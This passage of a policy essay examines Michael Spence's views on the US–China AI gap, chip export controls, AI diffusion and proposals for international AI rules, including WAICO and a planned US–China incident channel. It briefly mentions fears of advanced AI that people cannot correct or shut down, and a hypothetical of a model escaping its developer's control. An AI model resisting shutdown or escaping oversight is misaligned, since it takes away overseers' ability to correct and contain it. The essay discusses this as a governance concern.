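Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private test of moving software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two models score almost the same on easy tests, so a gap of 2 or 3 percent may hide a large difference on harder work. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and used some that developers couldn't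 have trained on. Its estimate is also close to Epoch AI's average.

In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap with American models on some tasks but not others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. In the British and American cyber tests, however, it failed to gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average.

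Something similar happened to its successor on a single index. In October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a profile of the model by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave it a score of 55 and ranked it fourth. The company then introduced harder tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) notes that Kimi now scores 47 and ranks twelfth, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. 祁 thinks the revision was reasonable because the new tests give more weight to long, independent work. Yet in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record.

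Chinese labs have kept advancing, so Spence was right about that. The broader measures suggest that they trail US labs by about half a year, and by more on difficult tasks.

### The shortage of computing power

Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls had slowed China in the near term but were unlikely to halt it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he also blames a shortage of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. So Chinese labs would have less computing power than their American rivals even without the controls.

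Beijing has added to the shortage. According to Graylin, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but the Chinese government required companies to get approval to buy them, and Nvidia had apparently sold none. This makes sense if Beijing wants its companies to switch to domestic chips.

Chinese buyers have begun to switch to domestic chips. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent. Market share overstates China's technical progress because it rises when a foreign supplier leaves, even if local chips are no better. Chinese factories still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and making advanced chips on older machines costs more and produces more defects.

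China also had ambitious plans for its chip industry by 2014, long before these controls. Chan thinks the controls turned those plans into a much more urgent national effort and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. If so, the controls would slow China at first but eventually make it a stronger competitor.

Chinese labs have also found ways around the controls. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, training it on the answers of a stronger model, Anthropic's Fable. In *White House*, Stan (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If these accusations are true, they support Spence's view that technology leaks, and Kimi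 K3 is weak evidence of how well Chinese labs would do without American chips and models.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a new rule that it said would prevent companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined power. That equals roughly 760 H100s, each rated at about 15,800. By comparison, xAI's largest computing cluster had 200,000 in early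 2025. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

Suppliers also need licenses to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. These countries now face restrictions because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing, as Spence feared in 2023.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the best early evidence of the rule's effect. Unnamed sources said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had already missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could push the release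 into 2027.

These are forecasts, and Moonshot's depends on a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. Labs may also find ways to compensate. Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says performs like much larger ones. But if Moonshot's estimate is right, "slightly" is too weak a word. Even if each new model still arrived as close to the American frontier as before, waiting a year between releases instead of six months would leave Moonshot up to six months further behind before it caught up again.

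### Why Spence puts diffusion first

In his 2025 column *Michael Spence points out that the returns on today's investments*, Spence argued that the payoff from AI will depend "far more on diffusion than development". A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the leading models, but every economy can use them.

He expects productivity to follow a J-curve as companies adopt AI. They first spend heavily on equipment, software, data, training and new ways of working. Productivity dips because these investments take effort and yield little at first, then rises as they begin to produce results. If only a few industries adopt AI, the rise will be small.

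A calculation, not from Spence, shows why adoption can matter more than having the best model. Suppose a top model raises output by 20 percent in firms that produce 10 percent of a country's GDP. GDP rises by 2 percent. If a weaker model raises output by only 15 percent but reaches firms that produce 40 percent of GDP, GDP rises by 6 percent.

Spence thinks AI spreads fastest when software companies add it to products that people already use. Developers can also build on a company's model through an online connection, or adapt open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The barriers he lists are unreliable electricity, poor internet access, scattered data, and shortages of skills and computing power.

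That last barrier makes it harder to use the column as an argument against export controls. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, and running them for a whole economy takes many chips. The Foundation for American Innovation expects China's dependence on stockpiled chips and foreign cloud providers to limit diffusion too.

According to Spence, China's government encourages large technology companies to build open models and gives them particular sectors to work on, such as health care, autonomous driving, robotics and logistics, while the United States leaves adoption mostly to private firms. He thinks the American approach will work in technology, finance and professional services, but not in sectors such as health care and construction, where firms may lack good data, skills or scale. He wants Washington to guide adoption sector by sector, as it has long guided defense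 innovation.

Spence may give Beijing too much credit. Graylin, who also thinks diffusion matters most, says Chinese companies released open models for commercial reasons: Alibaba wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. State direction hasn't guaranteed leadership either. Autonomous driving is one of Spence's examples, but Chan says many regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the global leaders.

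### Do robot counts measure AI diffusion?

As evidence that China's approach works, Spence pointed out that 54 percent of the robots installed worldwide in 2024 were in China. The country had just over two million robots in use, which he described as almost half the world total.

These figures mostly measure factory automation. Many industrial robots repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint, and need no modern AI. China also has a lot of factories, and Spence put its share of world manufacturing output at over 30 percent. Its share of new robots was therefore at most 1.8 times its share of output, which is still impressive but much less so than the raw count.

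Robots that depend on AI are at an earlier stage. Chan reports that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, built just over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, about 0.25 percent of China's installed stock of robots. According to Caixin Global, Stanford's AI Index found that robots succeeded in only 12 percent of real-world tasks.

The robot count shows that China has the engineers, suppliers and factories to put smarter robots to work once they are good enough. Better evidence of whether AI itself is spreading would be how many firms use it regularly, in which sectors, and whether their costs fall. Robot counts also don't measure AI use in hospitals or on building sites, where Spence thinks adoption most needs help.

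### When a few months might matter

If the main benefit of AI comes from ordinary businesses, a lead of about six months matters little. A hospital that needs years to organize its records can wait for the next model. Even armed forces may be slow to use a lead. Graylin says American military certification can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that the United States used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations against Iran.

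Cyberattacks are different, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it works. A lead could also compound if AI does more of the work of building better AI. 祁 suspects this is one reason American labs are pulling ahead again. In these cases, a six-month delay could hurt China far more than Spence's argument about diffusion implies, because his column covers economic returns, not military advantage or a compounding lead.

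## What international rules does he want for AI, and could they be agreed?

Spence has called for international rules most consistently on cyberattacks, first in 2022 and again in 2026. He wants limits on cyber weapons, a global body for digital security and some basic rules on AI in war. He has described each in only a sentence or two, mostly in interviews. He has not said what a treaty would forbid, who would check that countries complied or what would happen to a country that broke it.

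### Rules against dangerous uses

In November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Body asked Spence whether the major powers might accept an international organization with rules on data. Spence said a global institution for digital security would be "highly desirable", but "national priorities will have to dominate". He wanted governments to extend the existing agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to cyber weapons, which do more damage as societies depend more on digital systems. He also thought countries could experiment with rules on data security and privacy and learn from one another, though none of these ideas was specific to AI.

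The weapons treaties are a mixed precedent. International inspectors visit nuclear sites and chemical plants, but the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and many of the laboratories and organisms that could be used to make such weapons are also useful in medicine. Cyber weapons resemble biological ones because a government can easily copy and hide software, and security teams use similar tools to find weaknesses in their own systems. A ban on certain attacks would therefore be more practical than a ban on owning the tools.

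Spence's 2026 suggestions are mostly of that kind. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, a Straits Times article based on an interview, reports his view that international cooperation on AI governance will be unavoidable. Spence was less sure that the major powers share enough interests to agree on basic rules, such as rules to prevent autonomous warfare and to stop governments and others from using AI to attack critical digital infrastructure.

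The second rule would be easier to check than the first. A country usually notices when someone shuts down its power grid, although it may take months to prove who did it. But a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a human operator, and a software update can turn one into the other.

Spence also told Khanna that open models are fine in general, but if a Chinese one proves dangerous, "they'll have to close it – or all hell could break loose." He pointed to Anthropic, which had given its Claude Mythos model only to a small group of trusted institutions. But nobody can close an open model after its release, because other people already have copies, so someone would have to test it first and have the power to stop its publication. British and American officials tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, but neither government can order a Beijing company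 to withhold a model. Spence didn't say whether China should decide alone or follow a standard other countries had helped write.

### Rules on access

In a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, Spence and James Manyika, who was by then at Google, argued that AI would be very hard to contain, but that getting it to spread "in the right way" would require "new forms of international economic governance". They worried that emerging economies might get access slowly and unevenly now that governments restrict the movement of technology and capital. The call for new forms of governance is Spence's most ambitious statement about AI governance, but he and Manyika didn't say what those forms would be, and the idea may be Manyika's as much as Spence's.

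Writing alone a year later, Spence (2024) proposed no international rules. In *AI's Promise for the Global Economy*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he said that regulation against misuse was already under way around the world, but that policies to spread AI and train workers were weak by comparison. He wanted governments to strengthen those policies without giving up on safety. He had also complained about this imbalance in 2023.

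Chatham House, a London think tank, argues the opposite, that governments have largely put investment ahead of regulation. It notes that the European Union set aside just €1 billion to carry out its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Spence may have been right about what policymakers were discussing in 2023 and 2024, but his complaint doesn't accurately describe where the money goes.

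### What he leaves to national governments

Spence is more specific about domestic regulation. He told Khanna that nationalizing AI infrastructure was "probably a bad idea", because governments are generally bad at managing rapid innovation. But he accepted that parts of it might become regulated utilities, like electricity networks. In the IMF article he called for effective competition policy and more computing power for academic researchers. In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2023), he said governments should settle copyright and other intellectual property rights, which he called "really hard problems".

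In the same interview, he said that regulating across borders is "less straightforward" than regulating at home, though he was talking about Elon Musk's satellite and social-media businesses. Khanna mentions that Spence advises Google, which has a direct interest in how governments regulate AI.

### Loss of control and limits on models

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of advanced AI and be unable to correct or shut down a system pursuing goals they didn't intend. In these essays and interviews, Spence doesn't propose a rule to address this, or call for binding limits on how capable AI models may become or how much computing power companies may use to train them. The closest he comes is his remark about closing dangerous open models.

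Spence told the Washington AI Network that serious people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, thought AI posed an existential risk, but he didn't say whether he agreed. The Foreign Affairs essay mentions the danger of giving AI systems "too much control", but its example is a model that made up titles for a reading list. It also mentions a May 2023 open letter about the risk of extinction, which Manyika signed and Spence did not.

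The essay concludes that AI is most likely to widen existing economic disparities, not cause a catastrophe. That may well be true, but the most likely risk isn't necessarily the one that most needs a treaty. A 2 percent chance of a catastrophe could justify more international effort than a 50 percent chance of slower growth in poor countries. National governments can also do a lot about inequality on their own, whereas one country's safety rules don't protect it from a dangerous model built elsewhere.

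### Who would run the rules?

Spence's ideas about AI are part of a larger plan to repair international institutions. In his November 2022 column, which Diplomatic Courier also published, he set out conditions for a "new, more complicated iteration of multilateralism". The United States and China would have to build some trust. The system would have to leave room for national security and for supply chains that favor friendly countries. International organizations would need more money and fairer governance, and countries would have to respect their authority "not only when it is convenient".

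That last condition is hard to reconcile with what he told Body the same month. If national priorities dominate a digital-security institution, its members will ignore it when its rules conflict with those priorities. Governments could accept an institution's authority over trade or climate finance while keeping an exception for security, but rules on cyber weapons and military AI would fall almost entirely within that exception.

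*Permacrisis* (2023), which Spence wrote with the former British prime minister Gordon Brown and the economist Mohamed El-Erian, has more definite proposals for existing institutions. Spence told the Washington AI Network that the World Bank would become a bank for global public goods, which benefit people across borders, such as a stable climate. It would get much more capital, and voting power would follow economic weight. The IMF would get a wider mandate to supervise a financial system that includes digital currencies. Neither proposal would give anyone authority over AI models. Spence credited these ideas largely to Brown, although in The Jordan Times' *Industrial policy, AI and growth models* (2023) he said all the authors take responsibility for the whole book.

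Spence said that "Belgium shouldn't have the same voice as China anymore". China already has several times as many votes as Belgium at the World Bank, but he is right that its share of votes is far below its share of the world economy. But the countries with too many votes have to agree to give some up. Major changes at the IMF need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block them alone. Institutions that are "too beholden to their major shareholders", as Spence wrote in his April 2023 Project Syndicate column, are also unlikely to lead their own reform. He told The Jordan Times that this part of the book's program would probably be the hardest to carry out, partly because "no single power calls the shots."

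After Trump's April 2025 tariffs, Spence wrote in the Taipei Times that Europe, China and other economies might rebuild many multilateral institutions over time without the United States. This could work for trade, because countries that lower barriers among themselves benefit even if the United States stays out. It would work much less well for AI safety, because American companies build most of the leading models, and an agreement without the United States would miss many of the systems that most need to be covered.

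Trust between the United States and China may also depend on how much the chip controls slow China down. Spence told the Washington AI Network that officials on both sides were trying to "ring fence" strategic technologies and keep the rest of trade open. He added that the United States could probably slow China down "a fair amount in the short and medium run". A month earlier he had told China Daily that denying China technology would slow it "slightly". If the larger estimate is right, Beijing has more reason to see the controls as an attempt to hold China back and to distrust American proposals for joint rules.

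### Can open models make up for weak rules?

Many countries could gain from AI without waiting for a treaty. In *Why Emerging Economies Are Embracing AI*, which opens with the enthusiasm he found on a recent visit to Kazakhstan, Spence (2025) argues that emerging economies can adapt open models to their own needs in finance, health care and education, even though most breakthrough models come from the United States and China. This gives them a more active role than he had described a year earlier in the IMF article, where he said most were likely to be consumers of other countries' AI for some time.

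It also gives them some independence. A Kazakh bank that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides, but the bank depends on foreign companies for the next version and usually for the chips to run it. Some Southeast Asian countries now face American licensing rules on those chips. The bank can test the model on its own tasks, but few countries have the experts and computers to test whether it could help someone attack their infrastructure.

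Spence's two positions on open models are also in tension. He wants emerging economies to use them, but he wants developers to close any that are dangerous. As models improve, the most useful ones will often be among the most dangerous, since the ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. If developers restrict their best models to trusted institutions, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a government outside the group can't use them to strengthen its defenses. An international rule could set out who qualifies as trusted and on what terms. Spence hasn't proposed one, so for now American and Chinese companies and their governments decide.

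### Why enforceable agreements are so hard

Chatham House argues that enforceable AI agreements are "politically untenable" for both the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own companies and currently prefers not to, so it has no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training methods. Smaller countries care more about getting access to AI than about strict rules. The UN works by consensus, which tends to produce weak agreements. Regulators also often have to rely on what developers tell them.

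The point about inspections is the strongest. The repeated trade game described earlier, in which δ is the probability of playing again, assumed that each country could see what the other was doing. Suppose instead that each country detects the other's breach only with probability p. A country that breaks the bargain once gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3). If caught, it loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3), so its expected loss is pδ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain pays when that loss is at least 1, which means δ(1 + p) ≥ 1. With certain detection, δ must be at least 1/2, as before. With a one-in-four chance of detection, it must be at least 0.8. If neither country can detect a breach, the bargain fails however long they expect to deal with each other.

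By this reasoning, Spence's narrow list has an advantage over more ambitious plans, except for his rule on autonomous weapons. Governments can notice an attack on a power grid without inspecting anyone's models, but a secret training run is much harder to detect.

Chatham House's point about American incentives is weaker. Washington can't regulate Chinese labs, and a dangerous open model from one of them could reach American criminals within hours. That gives the United States a reason to want at least some common rules, even if its own companies would have to follow them too.

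The think tank expects that serious governance may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Spence made a similar point about domestic policy, telling Khanna that a major security incident could bring severe regulation and deflate the AI investment boom.

### Cooperation without a treaty

J.P. Singh, a professor at George Mason University, is more hopeful in Project Syndicate's *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (2026). His team analyzed the national AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016, along with documents from international organizations. They used topic modeling, which identifies topics from words that tend to occur together and treats each document as a mixture of those topics. One group, made up of EU countries, tries to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns. Another, made up of Latin American countries,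 builds on existing digital infrastructure. Spain belonged to both groups. Singh concludes that governments are learning from one another and that "something like global cooperation is already taking place".

This is close to the learning from peers that Spence described in 2022, and governments can do it without anyone's permission. But similar documents don't prove that one government influenced another, because countries with similar problems may arrive at similar plans separately. Publishing a strategy also doesn't commit a government to following it. In Singh's results, neither the United States nor China groups with any other country, so this kind of learning is weakest between the two governments whose agreement matters most for advanced models.

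### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own institution. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a statement from China's foreign ministry, the organization is an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia were among the signatories, and the UN secretary-general attended.

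SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined WAICO soon afterward and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The organization was still working out its leadership and governance. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify, and that WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and on building skills and capacity in developing countries.

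The organization partly fits Spence's 2025 prediction that others would build institutions without Washington, but it lacks the broad sponsorship he imagined. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names three European signatories, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Analysts cited there describe the organization as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. At a UN meeting the week before the signing, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good.

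Spence's complaint about major shareholders could easily apply to this organization too. China proposed and hosts it, and if China also provides most of its funding, the staff will find it hard to criticize Chinese companies. Smaller members could still use it to ask for things they can't get alone, such as safety test results for the Chinese models they adapt. But its emphasis on training and partnerships seems to suit Spence's goal of wider access better than his rules on warfare and cyberattacks.

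### The US–China incident channel

Those rules depend more on direct talks between Washington and Beijing. In November 2023, after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, Spence called cooperation on technologies, "including their use in war", probably a good step forward. According to the Chinese account of talks in Washington in September 2026, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to strengthen communication between their militaries in a crisis. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but in light of it, Chatham House's claim that rivalry has brought global discussions to "a standstill"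 looks too strong.

The planned agenda goes further than anything Spence has proposed. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover assessing advanced models before companies deploy them and keeping humans in charge. He said Trump had ordered the dialogue on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

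The talks had not begun by mid-November, and practical details were still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A threshold matters because sending a warning can put a government at a disadvantage. If an American model escaped its developer's control, telling Beijing quickly might help contain the damage but would also reveal a weakness to a rival. Without a clear duty to report, each government could decide that its own incident wasn't serious enough to mention.
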